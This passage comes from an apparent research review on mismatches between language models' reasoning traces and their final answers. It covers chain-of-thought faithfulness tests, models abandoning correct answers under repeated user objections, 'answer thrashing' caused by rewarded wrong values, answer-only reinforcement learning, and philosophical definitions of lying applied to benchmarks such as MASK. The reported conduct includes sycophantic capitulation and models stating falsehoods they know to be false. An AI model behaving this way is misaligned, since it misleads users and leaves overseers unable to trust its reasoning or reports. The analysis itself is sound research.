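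This complicates re-elicitation. If the prompt contains a user's wrong figure, the model might follow the trace in one set-up and the user in the other. The new answer then reflects the order of the text as much as the trace.

### Should the answer depend only on the trace?

Most of these tests treat a strong influence of the trace on the answer as a sign of faithfulness. nostalgebraist disputes this in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), arguing that the tests check whether the answer depends only on the trace, when they should check whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

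An answer can be independent of the trace even when the trace accurately describes the model's reasoning. If a question is easy, the model may work out the answer at once, and the same internal reasoning may then produce both the trace and the answer. Changing the trace then won't change the answer. An answer can also depend entirely on a misleading trace, if the wording carries a hidden message different from the visible argument.

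The post also questions whether such dependence is desirable. Suppose someone asks you which language people speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just before the last word of your answer. Saying "French" would contradict what you seemed to be saying, but it would be true. A model that ignores a mistake planted in its trace is in much the same position, and a test that rewards it for following the trace encourages it to give an answer it has reason to think is false.

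This is a good objection to reading Xiong and colleagues' low rates as a fault in the models. It also gives a harmless explanation of why larger models in Lanham and colleagues' tests depended less on their traces. But it is less useful for explaining natural mismatches in which the trace was right. Nobody planted the 148,535, and the model replaced this correct answer with a wrong one. The model can't have been correcting the trace, unless it consistently answers 147,535 when asked directly, in which case the trace contradicted its usual answer.

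Another reply is that a trace can leave something out without being unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, criticise tests that mark a trace as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that affected the answer. They argue that a short text can't include everything that influenced a model. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed such a test were faithful by other measures. But an omission matters more when a trace derives 148,535 and the model answers 147,535 because the user suggested it, since the trace then leaves out the whole reason for the difference.

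Researchers can look for an influence missing from the trace by changing the suspected source and the trace separately. Suppose the trace reaches 148,535 but the model answers 147,535, which the user had suggested. If researchers change the suggestion to 151,535, keep the trace as it is, and the answer becomes 151,535, the suggestion produced the answer. If there is no obvious source to test, they can replace 148,535 throughout the trace with, say, 162,907. If the model then answers 162,907 with an occasional misprint, it was taking its answer from the trace, and the original error was probably a slip. If it still answers 147,535, the answer came from elsewhere. If it answers 148,535, it has probably redone the sum, so the test is inconclusive.

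### Unfaithfulness and intent

A mismatch is unfaithful if the trace leaves out or misstates what caused the answer. This can happen with very different purposes, or with none. Suppose a developer trains a model on worked solutions paired with answers from a faulty key. The model might learn to write correct derivations and then give the kind of wrong answer found in the key. Its traces would be unfaithful because they would not show where the answers came from, but this could happen without any aim to mislead. In version D, the trace includes a stated aim to mislead and may be entirely faithful.

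Hao and colleagues go further in interpreting the answers to their follow-up questions. They describe the models as concealing the inserted thoughts, and report that internal signals associated with sycophancy and deception were strongly active while the models gave false explanations. Those signals are a reason to investigate further, but the low rates of admission may have a simpler explanation. People who leave Einstein off a list often say they wanted a wider range of fields, and a model trained on human writing may give that reason because it is the usual one.

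## Answers changed by user pressure or by training

User pressure and training can both cause a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its final answer. A user who keeps objecting can get a model to drop a correct answer that its reasoning still supports. Training that rewarded a wrong value can lead a model to print that value after deriving the right one. Training that rewards only the final answer can also leave the reasoning and the answer inconsistent. These mismatches aren't random, but they aren't clearly lies either. How to classify them depends on whether the model knew the answer was wrong, whether it could have answered otherwise, and whether the wrong answer served an aim.

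### A user who keeps objecting

Li and colleagues tested what happens when a user disputes a model's answer eight times in a row without offering new evidence. Some objections only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"). Others appealed to hurt feelings, majority opinion or the user's expertise, one called the answer stupid, and two named a wrong answer. On maths questions, the wrong answer was either the solution to a different problem or an altered version of the correct answer, for example with two digits swapped. The researchers shuffled the order of the objections for each question and kept the earlier conversation in the model's input. They used 700 questions each from MT-Consistency (four-option general knowledge questions), MMLU-Pro (mostly ten-option questions) and GSM8K (maths problems).

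Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C on a question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. When the user asked whether it was sure, it went over the options in a new trace that ended with "The answer is C", but gave D in its reply. Li and colleagues call this pattern "unfaithful capitulation".

Their main measure covers questions that the model first answers correctly and later gets wrong. They check whether the trace of the first wrong reply still reached the right answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B.

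| Questions | Thinking | Answers that switched to wrong (%) | Trace still right at first switch (%) | 95% interval | First switches counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 12.0 | 50.7 | 39–62 | 67 |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 30.1 | 12.8 | 9–19 | 179 |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5 | 50.0 | 35–65 | 40 |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1 | 14.6 | 9–24 | 82 |
| GSM8K | On | 4.3 | 32.0 | 17–52 | 25 |

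When the researchers removed the options from the MT-Consistency questions and had the model answer in its own words, the trace was still right at 55.1 per cent of first switches, so the effect doesn't depend on choosing a letter. The GSM8K figure may be lower because a calculation is closely tied to its answer, but its interval runs up to 52 per cent, so the true rate could be as high as on the other sets.

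Li and colleagues compare Qwen with thinking on and off and conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer. The percentages exaggerate this effect because they are shares of the switched answers, and Qwen switched much less often with thinking on. If the switching rates refer to questions that Qwen first got right, it switched on 12 out of 100 such questions from MT-Consistency with thinking on, and the trace was still right in about 6 of them. With thinking off, it switched on 30, and the trace was still right in about 4. For MMLU-Pro, the same calculation gives about 9 switches per 100 questions where the trace was still right with thinking on, and 5 with it off.

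Thinking thus added between two and four wrong answers per hundred cases in which the trace was right, and removed more than 20 per hundred in which the trace didn't keep the right answer either. As with GPT-4's multiplication, total errors fell, but a larger share of them followed a right trace.

The comparison has other problems. The same model answered the same questions in both conditions, but it switched its answers on a different set of questions in each, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. Li and colleagues also don't specify what the judge read as the trace when thinking was off. If it read the visible reply, which contained the wrong answer, it would naturally have returned that answer as the conclusion, and trace and answer would agree almost automatically.

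The same doubt applies to Gemma-4-31B-it, which reasoned inside its reply and ended with a line stating its final answer. Its trace was still right at 4 of 21 first switches on MT-Consistency and 2 of 9 on MMLU-Pro. For GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in a separate channel, the counts were 12 of 14 and 9 of 17. Li and colleagues infer that the effect depends on a separate channel, though they treat these small samples as only supporting evidence. The two models also differ in many other ways.

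Even the figure of one half for Qwen is rough. In an earlier set of runs with a fixed order of objections and a different judge, Qwen3-32B's trace was still right at 69 per cent of first switches with thinking on and 23 per cent with it off. Thinking raised the rate in all five sizes of Qwen3 tested, from 37 to 51 per cent in the smallest, so it is clearer that thinking raises the rate than by how much. The MMLU-Pro count is also smaller than expected. Forty switches at a rate of 17.5 per cent imply that Qwen first got about 230 questions right, which is a third of the 700. Either Qwen did badly on this set, or many questions or switches were dropped before the count.

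### Whether the traces really ended on the right answer

All of these figures depend on how Qwen3-32B itself judged the traces, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 260 of them again, including 100 that Qwen had labelled as right traces with wrong answers. For those 100, GPT-4o chose the same letter as Qwen in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and chose a different letter in one. It found a clear conclusion in each of 100 cases where both trace and answer were right.

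The 13 abstentions suggest that some of the apparent mismatches would count as undetermined under the earlier rule for wavering traces. If 14 per cent of the first switches with a right trace were also doubtful, the rate with thinking on would fall from about 50 to about 43 per cent. Li and colleagues write in one place that their count is a lower bound and in another that it may be slightly too high, which the abstentions support.

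The second judge couldn't catch errors caused by the length limit, because both judges saw traces cut to 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 English words. Reasoning models often write more than that. If the cut kept the beginning, the judges would have missed any later change of answer. A trace that endorsed C early on and switched to D near the end would look like correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, rather than a revision. This could happen fairly often, since a model responding to an objection might well restate its old answer before reconsidering it. Giving a judge the last 6,000 characters instead would be an easy check.

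### What happens between the trace and the letter

Li and colleagues also measured which answer Qwen3-32B was most likely to give after its reasoning ended. They extended the trace with a short phrase introducing an answer, then read the probability of each answer letter as the next token. The table shows the results for three combinations of trace and answer.

| Trace | Answer given | Cases | Right letter most probable (%) | Mean probability of right letter |
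|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 200 | 98.0 | 0.96 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 83.8 | 0.82 |
| Wrong | Right | 197 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

The researchers repeated the test with three other introductory phrases, including one from the model's own output. When the trace was right but the final answer was wrong, the right letter was the most probable in 84 to 91 per cent of cases. They conclude that the model had the right answer available and that something overrode it before the letter appeared.

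But a model selects each token according to its probability, so only chance can lead it to select an unlikely one. Chance could explain some of the 80 wrong answers. It can't plausibly explain the bottom row, where the model gave the right letter in 197 cases although the probe assigned that letter an average probability of only 5 per cent. So the probabilities when Qwen printed its answer must usually have differed from those the probe measured.

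The most likely reason is that the probe forced an answer immediately after the trace, whereas in an ordinary reply the model may write several sentences before it gives a letter. In those sentences it could reconsider the question, respond to the user's objection and argue for another option, as in some explanations from Xiong and colleagues' tests. If that happened here, then in some cases of unfaithful capitulation the model revised its answer in the visible reply, and the final answer follows from the reasoning just before it. The tonsil reply, as Li and colleagues quote it, gives D immediately, so it is a clearer mismatch between trace and answer.

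Li and colleagues suggest that the model's attention to a wrong letter named by the user makes the final answer depart from the trace's conclusion. This fits their report that the harm occurs mostly in rounds where the user names a wrong letter. But the probe measured only the probabilities of the answer letters, so it can't show where the model's attention went.

### A failed attempt at repair

Li and colleagues found that using the trace to correct the answer when the two disagreed lowered final accuracy by 2.6 points on MT-Consistency and 1.7 on MMLU-Pro. Whenever the judge's letter differed from the model's answer, they had the model answer again in line with that letter. On MT-Consistency, the new answer corrected an error in 13 per cent of these cases and did harm in 56 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 19 and 35 per cent. On GSM8K, the procedure did no harm and made almost no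 difference.

The researchers explain this by saying that a trace written under pressure contains both the right option and the user's option, so a rewritten answer may use either. A simpler explanation may be that most of the disagreements on MT-Consistency were the opposite of unfaithful capitulation, with a right answer after a trace that the judge had read as wrong. This follows if "harm" means that the new answer replaced a right one, because in unfaithful capitulation the answer is already wrong. The procedure can't tell the two kinds of disagreement apart because it doesn't have the correct answers.

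The failure is therefore weak evidence about how reliable the trace is when a model truly capitulates. But it does show that a developer can't assume the trace is better than the answer when the two disagree in a conversation like this.

### Did the model know better?

In unfaithful capitulation, there is fairly good evidence that the model knew the right answer. Qwen answered correctly before the user objected, and the later trace reached the same answer. But one correct reply doesn't establish a consistent pattern, and Qwen may have switched on the questions where its first answer was partly luck. Asking each of those questions 20 times, each in a new conversation, would show whether Qwen believed the right answer in the behavioural sense.

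The model could apparently also have answered differently, since the probe showed that it would usually have given the right letter if it had answered immediately.

It is less clear whether the wrong answer served an aim. When the user has named an answer, an obvious possible aim is to agree with them, and changing the letter they name would test this. But "Are you sure?" doesn't name an answer, and answering D about the tonsils didn't agree with any claim the user had made. A model may just have learned that the answer usually changes after someone challenges it. Whether giving in is a form of lying depends partly on whether such a habit can count as an intention.

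All of these results come from open models with about 32 billion parameters or fewer. Larger current models also yield to some kinds of pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often follows a developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) to assert something it knows to be false, when it judges the harm to be low. A developer who writes such instructions is requesting a false statement, whereas a user who only expresses doubt is not.

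### A wrong value that training rewarded

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case from training in which the model worked out the correct answer but gave a different one. The model had to find the area of a triangle, S. It reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but kept writing 48. It noticed the error, corrected it and made it again, and at one point wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident." Later it blamed a demon and said it would type 48 because its fingers were possessed. In its reply, the model multiplied both sides by −2 and got 24, then gave the area as 48 in the final box.

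The reasoning before the reply wavers, but the reply contains a clean derivation that ends on 24. The model said it would type 48, but that was only a plan and doesn't change the conclusion. This is therefore a real mismatch between the trace's correct conclusion and the wrong final answer.

Anthropic calls the behaviour "answer thrashing" and often found it on problems where the stored answer was wrong. In this case, training had rewarded 48 more than 24. At this stage of training, a grader compares the model's answers with stored ones, and rewarded outputs become more likely. If the grader checks only the final answer, an attempt that derives 24 but boxes 48 earns the reward. After enough repetition, the wording of the problem alone may make 48 likely.

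Anthropic looked for signs of this inside the model by tracing the answer "48" backwards with an attribution graph, a map of which internal features contributed to an output. The graph led to a feature that promotes the output "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. The researchers also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, to a token from the problem statement. Its descriptions included a recognised geometry problem whose "standard answer is 48".

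These findings indicate that the wrong answer originated before the model began reasoning, which reading the trace could not have established. However, they come from one transcript, and an oracle's description may be inaccurate. Changing the triangle's measurements would be a useful check. If the model solved the new problem without trouble, its tendency to answer 48 would be specific to the original problem, not a sign of a general weakness in geometry.

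Anthropic also found that features related to panic, frustration and acknowledging one's own slips of the tongue or keyboard were active during many episodes of thrashing. A feature for acknowledging slips would probably respond to the written complaint about typing 48 by accident, whatever had caused the error, so its activity is not good evidence that the model was experiencing a slip.

In an interview about the behaviour, the model described its computation as "being overridden by something external to its reasoning". This isn't independent support for Anthropic's explanation, because the company shared drafts of the system card in some of these interviews.

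### How often thrashing occurs

In its later card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01 per cent of training transcripts, and about 70 per cent less often for that model than for Opus 4.6. If the 0.01 per cent refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03 per cent. Anthropic doesn't expect to see the behaviour at an appreciable rate in ordinary use.

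Few of these episodes ended in a mismatch. Mythos Preview usually recovered and completed its task or gave the right answer in the visible reply. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list, which is a failure but not a wrong value. So the rate at which this cause led to a wrong answer after correct reasoning must be well below one in 10,000 in Mythos Preview's training.

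In the later card, Anthropic also corrects its earlier explanation. Thrashing also occurs on text such as variable names in code, so Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause it, not just wrong stored answers. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on the card, describes two of the card's examples. In one, the model repeatedly writes "81.0 mW" when it is trying to give 405 or 810 mW. In the other, it tries to type the name UseDefaultIfEmpty and keeps producing UseFieldNameByDefault.

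More recent system cards measure "sustained uncertainty" in training, meaning that a model committed to an answer and changed its mind at least ten times. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the rate never exceeded 4 per cent for that model, compared with more than 10 per cent early in the training of Opus 4.8. In the card for Mythos 5.1, that model had the lowest rate of those compared. Neither card gives a separate rate for answer thrashing in training.

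These rates don't measure how often a model fails to write an answer it has settled on. In the Opus 5 example, the model found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and went back and forth 30 times before choosing because it was undecided about which was right. In the triangle transcript, the model kept deriving 24 but had trouble writing it. A trace of the first kind may be undetermined or end in a revision, so counting answer reversals would group honest indecision with failures to write a settled answer.

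### Whether 24 was the model's belief

The triangle case is a problem for the behavioural definition of belief, under which a model believes whatever it answers consistently in a neutral condition. The prompt was an ordinary maths problem with no pressure or hint, so if the model boxes 48 whenever it sees that problem, the definition implies that it believes the answer is 48. Yet the model derived 24 several times and wrote that 24 was the answer, which seems to be strong evidence that it knew better.

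A researcher can avoid this result by asking the question in several forms. If the model gives 24 when someone rewords the problem, or when it is given only the equation −½S = −12, then 48 is a response to one particular text, because a belief about the area should stay the same when the wording changes. A test that only repeats a question word for word can't separate a belief from a memorised response.

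The model may not have been able to answer otherwise on that occasion. Its repeated attempts to write 24 produced 48 again, although Mythos Preview's usual recovery shows that this tendency can sometimes be overcome. Re-elicitation might not help if the prompt includes the original problem, because the problem itself activated the tendency to say 48. Showing the model only the derivation would better test which value the trace supports.

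Training had rewarded the wrong answer, which explains how the tendency arose but doesn't show that the model was pursuing a reward when it answered 48. In the printed parts of the transcript, the model treats the error as an accident. Thrashing over variable names is also evidence against an aim, since it's hard to see what writing the wrong name would achieve. The closest human parallel is probably a slip in which a familiar habit replaces the intended action, though the model's habit came from an error in the training data and produced the same wrong value each time.

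### Training that rewards only the answer

A faulty answer key isn't necessary for training to separate reasoning from answers. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, studied models that take both images and text and whose training rewarded correct final answers, plus a small amount for the right format. The method was Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes several responses to the same question and training favours those that score above the group's average. A response with reward r has an advantage of

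A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a puzzle asks for a missing colour, the right answer is green, and the model answers green in two of its four responses. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

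| Trace concludes | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | 1 | +1 |
| Red | Green | 1 | +1 |
| Green | Red | 0 | −1 |
| Red | Red | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces the second response as much as the first, even though the second response's reasoning supports red. It discourages the third, which has correct reasoning but a wrong answer, as much as an ordinary error. If the answer key is correct, this kind of training should therefore reduce cases of correct reasoning with a wrong final answer, but not cases of wrong reasoning with a correct one. If the key wrongly listed red, training would reward the third response instead. The triangle problem could have taught a model to derive 24 and print 48 in the same way.

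Cao and colleagues trained four Qwen models with two to seven billion parameters on spatial questions, maths with diagrams, and visual puzzles. They saved versions from early, middle and late in training and collected about 719,000 responses to the training questions, then tested the final models on five separate benchmarks. GPT-5 extracted the conclusion of each reasoning trace and the final answer and judged whether they matched. A response counted as inconsistent if they differed or if the trace had no extractable conclusion. The inconsistency rate is the number of inconsistent responses divided by the number of valid ones.

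Inconsistency persisted throughout training and often increased. It was lower on spatial questions, which a model can often answer directly from the image, than on maths and puzzles. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was inconsistent in 8 to 16 per cent of responses, depending on the benchmark. The smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, was inconsistent in 18 per cent of responses on the spatial benchmark and in 100 per cent on one puzzle set.

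A rate of 100 per cent is unlikely to mean that every trace contradicted its answer. Cao and colleagues note that small models may write incomplete or empty reasoning, and under their definition a trace with no conclusion counts as inconsistent whatever the answer. Counting or excluding such responses can change the rate a great deal. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the MathVision benchmark, the main results give an inconsistency rate of 15.8 per cent, but a breakdown by correctness puts 60.7 per cent of responses in the two inconsistent groups. The lower figure may exclude unfinished responses that the higher one includes, since the maths training allowed only 512 tokens per response.

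As expected from the reward scheme, when the trace and the final answer disagreed, the final answer was correct more often than the trace's conclusion. In one example, two parallel lines cross a third, one angle is 50° and the question asks for another. The model wrongly wrote in its trace that the two angles were equal, which would make the answer 50°, but it chose 130°, the right option. It couldn't have chosen the answer its reasoning led to, because 50° wasn't among the options.

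On the main puzzle benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's final answer did not match its reasoning in about 16 per cent of responses. These mismatches comprised 12.9 per cent of responses where the final answer was right and 3.6 per cent where it was wrong. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer can therefore make up at most 3.6 per cent of responses, and probably less, because that group also includes reasoning that reached no conclusion or a different wrong one. Since most mismatches ended in a right answer, the overall rate overstates how often the model abandons correct reasoning.

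Cao and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to rewarding only the answer, which may let a model learn shortcuts that bypass its written reasoning. The results fit that account, but inconsistency could also rise during training because a model gets better at reading answers from images while its written explanations don't improve. When the answer is right and the trace is wrong, there is little point in asking whether the model knew better than to give that answer. When the answer is wrong, the study doesn't test what the model would have said if asked again. Wrong answers received no reward, so the training gives no reason to suspect that the model gave them to achieve some aim.

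### Rewarding consistency

To reduce the inconsistency, Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier to judge whether a trace supports its answer and added its score as a second reward. They calculated the advantages for correctness and consistency separately so that neither would dominate the other. On the main puzzle benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's inconsistency rate fell from 16.3 to 3.4 per cent and its accuracy rose from 76.1 to 76.6 per cent. But for Qwen2-VL-2B on MathVision, inconsistency rose from 47 to 55 per cent and accuracy fell.

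When the researchers added the two rewards, inconsistency on that puzzle benchmark fell to 0.55 per cent, but accuracy was lower, at 75.3 per cent. On the spatial questions, they also tried GPT-4o-mini instead of their own classifier as the judge of consistency. With GPT-4o-mini, there were fewer inconsistent responses (6.0 against 7.4 per cent) but more that were consistent and wrong (22.1 against 19.0 per cent).

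A model can satisfy a consistency reward by changing its answer to fit its reasoning or by changing its reasoning to fit its answer. If the answer is wrong because the model was trained on a faulty answer key, a strong enough consistency reward could teach it to stop deriving the correct value, 24, and argue for 48 instead. This would remove the mismatch, which was the only sign in the output that the model could work out the right value.

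## When a mismatch is a lie

A model that derives 148,535 and then tells the user 147,535 looks like a person who knows the truth and says something else. Whether it has lied depends on the definition of lying, which philosophers dispute. Several kinds of mismatch count as lies under some definitions but not others, including those where a model gives in to a user who doubts its answer.

### The conditions for lying

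The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry by James Mahon, starts from the most widely accepted definition. To lie is to tell another person something you believe is false, intending that person to believe it. This involves four conditions:

- Statement: the speaker says something, in words or other conventional signs. Keeping quiet about the truth is not a lie.
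- Untruthfulness: the speaker believes that the statement is false.
- Addressee: the speaker is addressing another person.
- Intention to deceive: the speaker intends that person to believe the statement.

On this definition, a true statement can be a lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that he is somewhere else. The prisoner is lying, even though the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery. Someone who falsely claims to have no homework is also lying, even if nobody believes it, but deceiving someone requires giving them a false belief.

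Most of the disagreement is about the intention to deceive. The philosopher Thomas Carson imagines a student who cheated but tells a dean he didn't. The student knows that the dean knows he is guilty, but also that the dean punishes only students who confess. He doesn't intend to be believed, yet Carson says he is lying. In *Lying and Deception* (2010), Don Fallis notes that even if philosophers like Carson are right, the standard definition might still capture the kind of lie that interests philosophers most.

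Philosophers who drop the intention condition usually replace it with another, since otherwise jokes and lines in a play would be lies. Carson requires the speaker to warrant the statement, that is, to guarantee at least implicitly that it is true. Jennifer Saul requires speakers to believe they are in a situation where what they say carries such a guarantee. She also has to exempt linguistic errors because, without the intention condition, nothing else in her definition would clearly prevent a slip of the tongue from being a lie.

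All these definitions are meant for people. A model can meet their conditions only if we read them functionally and take belief in the behavioural sense. On that reading, a model intends to deceive if it gives a false answer because that answer would mislead the reader.

### How MASK identifies a lie

The best-known attempt to measure lying this way comes from Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define lying as making a statement S that differs from the model's belief B, with the intent of causing someone to believe S. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a gap in it, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

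1. The researchers give the model a prompt that creates a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement. They also ask it about the same proposition three times without pressure. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions.
2. A language model reads the responses and extracts the value that each one commits to. A vague response has no value, and a model whose neutral answers are inconsistent has no belief on the point.
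3. A program compares the values. If S and B differ, the response counts as a lie. Evasive responses and cases with no belief do not.

That comparison doesn't involve the correct answer, which the researchers use only to measure accuracy, by checking whether B is true. A model that believed something false but stated the truth under pressure would therefore count as lying, like Sartre's prisoner.

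Among the leading models of early 2025, lie rates ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. People labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

The definition mentions intent, but none of the three steps checks for it. Ren and colleagues say that the intent to mislead is "built into the fabric of the examples". They chose situations where a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, and left out silly or clearly fictional ones, as well as prompts that told the model outright to lie. But a reason to say something false doesn't prove that the model acted on it, since a model under pressure to inflate a figure can also misprint it by accident.

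Ren and colleagues checked their labels against GPT-4o's reports about its own answers after they removed the pressure, and the two agreed in 83.6 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the statements conflicted with what GPT-4o would otherwise output, but weaker evidence of intent, because a model that had written a wrong figure by accident could also label it as wrong later.

A stricter version of the test is more likely to count slips as lies. It runs each pressure prompt ten times and records a lie if, in at least one run, the model states something it doesn't believe. This raised GPT-4o's measured lying rate from 44.5 to 63.0 per cent. If a model never lied but misprinted one answer in a hundred, this test would still record a lie on almost 10 per cent of examples.

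### Whether the model believes the right value

Lying depends on what the speaker believes at the time, which can differ from what a model usually answers. Suppose a model gets a hard sum right only half the time. On one run it derives the right value, writes that it will mislead the user, and gives a wrong one. Under MASK's rule, the model has no belief about the sum because its answers are inconsistent, so it can't have lied. But a person who works out a sum and then reports a different result is lying, even if they would have got the sum wrong on another day. Consistency is a sensible test of belief for facts a model has memorised, but it can miss a lie about a value the model has just calculated.

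Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France, and so also uses this fact when someone asks for directions to the capital. This suggests that a trace that goes on to use 148,535, say to work out a price per item, is better evidence that the model believes the figure than a trace that writes it only once.

A model may also have no belief either way. After a user asks "Are you sure?", it might give the old answer and a new one equal chances of being right. If it then states the new one flatly, it hasn't lied on the traditional definition, because it doesn't believe that answer is false. On Carson's definition, a speaker can lie without believing the statement is false, as long as they don't believe it is true. The model could therefore be lying if it warrants the answer and the answer is false.

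### Which part of the output is the assertion

If the reasoning is part of the reply, the user receives two incompatible answers, 148,535 in the reasoning and 147,535 on the answer line. The answer line alone would commit the model to 147,535, but the whole reply doesn't commit it to either number.

The answer line is more plausibly the assertion than the working is. Andreas Stokke, another philosopher who drops the intention condition, says that to assert something is to say it and propose that everyone in the conversation accept it. A line labelled as the final answer does this more clearly than a line of working, because it gives the user the value they asked for. The rest of the reply is still evidence against an attempt to deceive, since a model trying to hide the right value would be unlikely to print it two lines earlier.

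Reasoning in a separate, hidden channel is more like private notes. It isn't addressed to the user, so a false sentence there is not a lie to the user. For the same reason, writing the truth there doesn't excuse giving the user a false answer.

A misprint may not be a statement. According to Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, making a statement involves getting the hearer to think that you meant to use those words in their normal sense. Someone who means to type 148,535 but types 148,355 never meant to use the second number and doesn't intend anyone to believe it, so the traditional definition of lying excludes the case on both counts.

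### Evidence of an intention to deceive

A stated plan is the most obvious evidence of a lie, but it isn't conclusive. In version D, the model might have given the wrong answer even without the plan. Researchers can test this by deleting the plan from the trace and leaving the calculation. If the model then answers 148,535, the plan probably caused the false answer.

Most mismatches come with no stated plan, so researchers need evidence from the model's behaviour. They can check whether the errors depend on whom they help, as in the example of the buyer and the seller. A more direct test would vary whether the user can be misled. In one version of the prompt, the user says they can't check the multiplication, and in another they say they have already done it on a calculator. Misprints should be equally common in both. If the model gives 147,535 only to the user who can't check, it is acting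 as though the number is meant to be believed.

The visible explanation can also provide evidence of a lie. Suppose the hidden trace adds 2,435 to 146,100, but the explanation in the reply adds 2,435 to 145,100 and gets 147,535. The altered step makes the wrong answer look right, as a liar would want. But language models tend to write text that fits what they have already written or are about to write, so a model that had somehow settled on 147,535 might produce matching steps without aiming to deceive.

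The model's later behavior is weaker evidence. If it corrects itself as soon as someone asks about the answer, it probably made a slip. If it repeats the false value, it might be keeping up a lie, but it might also be copying its earlier answer, as small models often do.

Wanting to please the user doesn't rule out an intention to deceive, so that motive isn't enough to make a model's false answer honest. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a husband tells his wife that her ugly new dress looks good on her. He means well, but he intends her to believe something he thinks is false, so his white lie still counts as a lie on the traditional definition.

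### When the reader can see the trace

Users can sometimes see the reasoning trace that contradicts the answer. Calling the answer a lie may then seem strange, since anyone who reads the trace can find the right value.

A statement doesn't have to be believed to be a lie, but under the traditional definition the speaker must intend it to be believed. People may not be able to intend something they don't expect to achieve, so a speaker who expects to be disbelieved may lack that intention. In that case, the model's answer would not be a lie under this definition if the model expected the user to notice the contradiction.

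Definitions of lying that drop the intention condition still disagree about a model that prints its plan to mislead next to its answer. For Saul, speakers don't lie if everyone knows they are saying false things, as when a totalitarian state forces people to repeat slogans. The model could hardly be guaranteeing that its answer is true. Roy Sorensen would be more willing to call the answer a lie. He defines lying as asserting what you don't believe, and he thinks an assertion only has to be believable to someone who knows nothing else about the matter. By itself, 147,535 is a believable product. Critics reply that Sorensen never fully explains what an assertion is, and that nobody asserts something in the face of evidence that everyone can see.

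A visible trace is a good defence against the charge of lying only if the reader was likely to notice the contradiction. If the reply is two lines long, the user will probably see both numbers. If 300 lines of working come before the answer, many users will read only the last line, and a model could predict this.

This defence fails if the trace is hidden, because the user sees only the answer. The developer may still read the trace, but the model isn't addressing the developer. Someone who lies on the telephone is still lying even if a third person listening in knows the truth.

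When OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, ChatGPT showed users a summary of the reasoning, written by a separate model. If such a summary included the steps of multiplying the numbers and checking the sum but omitted the result, the user would have more reason to trust 147,535 than if they had seen no summary. But the answering model didn't write the summary, so the omission is not part of that model's lie.

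In many experiments, the only immediate reader is a grading program. Under the traditional definition, a person can't lie to a machine but can lie to other people through one, for example by entering false answers at a cash machine. A wrong answer to a grading program could therefore be a lie if the model gave it to mislead the researchers who would see the score.

### Five cases

The table gives the results of three tests on five kinds of output. The MASK column gives the result of using only MASK's comparison of S and B, for a model with a consistent belief except where noted.

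| Case | Traditional definition | Without the intention condition | MASK's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version D, hidden trace | Lie, if the plan drove the answer | Lie | Lie |
| Version A, a misprint | Not a lie | Not a lie, given Saul's exemption | Lie |
| Giving in after "Are you sure?" | Not shown to be a lie | Lie, if the model still believes its first answer and warrants the new one | Lie |
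| Boxing 48 after calling it wrong | Not a lie | Probably not a lie | Depends on how the neutral question is worded |
| A wrong answer the user asked for | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie |

If we ignore intent, we count the misprint as a lie. This has little effect on MASK's results, because misprints are rare and models state things they don't believe in a quarter to two-thirds of the examples. But if researchers applied the same comparison to plain arithmetic questions, where models have no reason to lie, misprints and similar accidents could make up every "lie" they found.

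When a model gives in to a user, the belief condition is often easier to establish than the intention. Qwen3-32B gave the right answer about tonsils, reached it again in its trace, and then answered D. To meet the traditional definition of lying, it would also have to intend the user to believe D. A habit of changing the answer whenever someone objects is not such an intention, because the habit would work the same way whatever the user came to believe.

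The case for calling a mismatch a lie is stronger if the user has suggested a wrong answer. The user may already believe that answer, so the model would not be trying to convince them of it, but it might be trying to make them think it agrees. The philosopher Bernard Williams counts this as lying, because his definition includes intending to mislead someone about what you believe.

In the triangle problem, the model called its 48 an accident and showed the correct derivation of 24 in its reply, so there is no sign that it wanted anyone to believe 48. Alan Donagan's stricter definition also requires the statement to have been made freely, which is doubtful here. MASK's comparison could give either result, because the model might answer 48 to the original problem and 24 to a reworded version.

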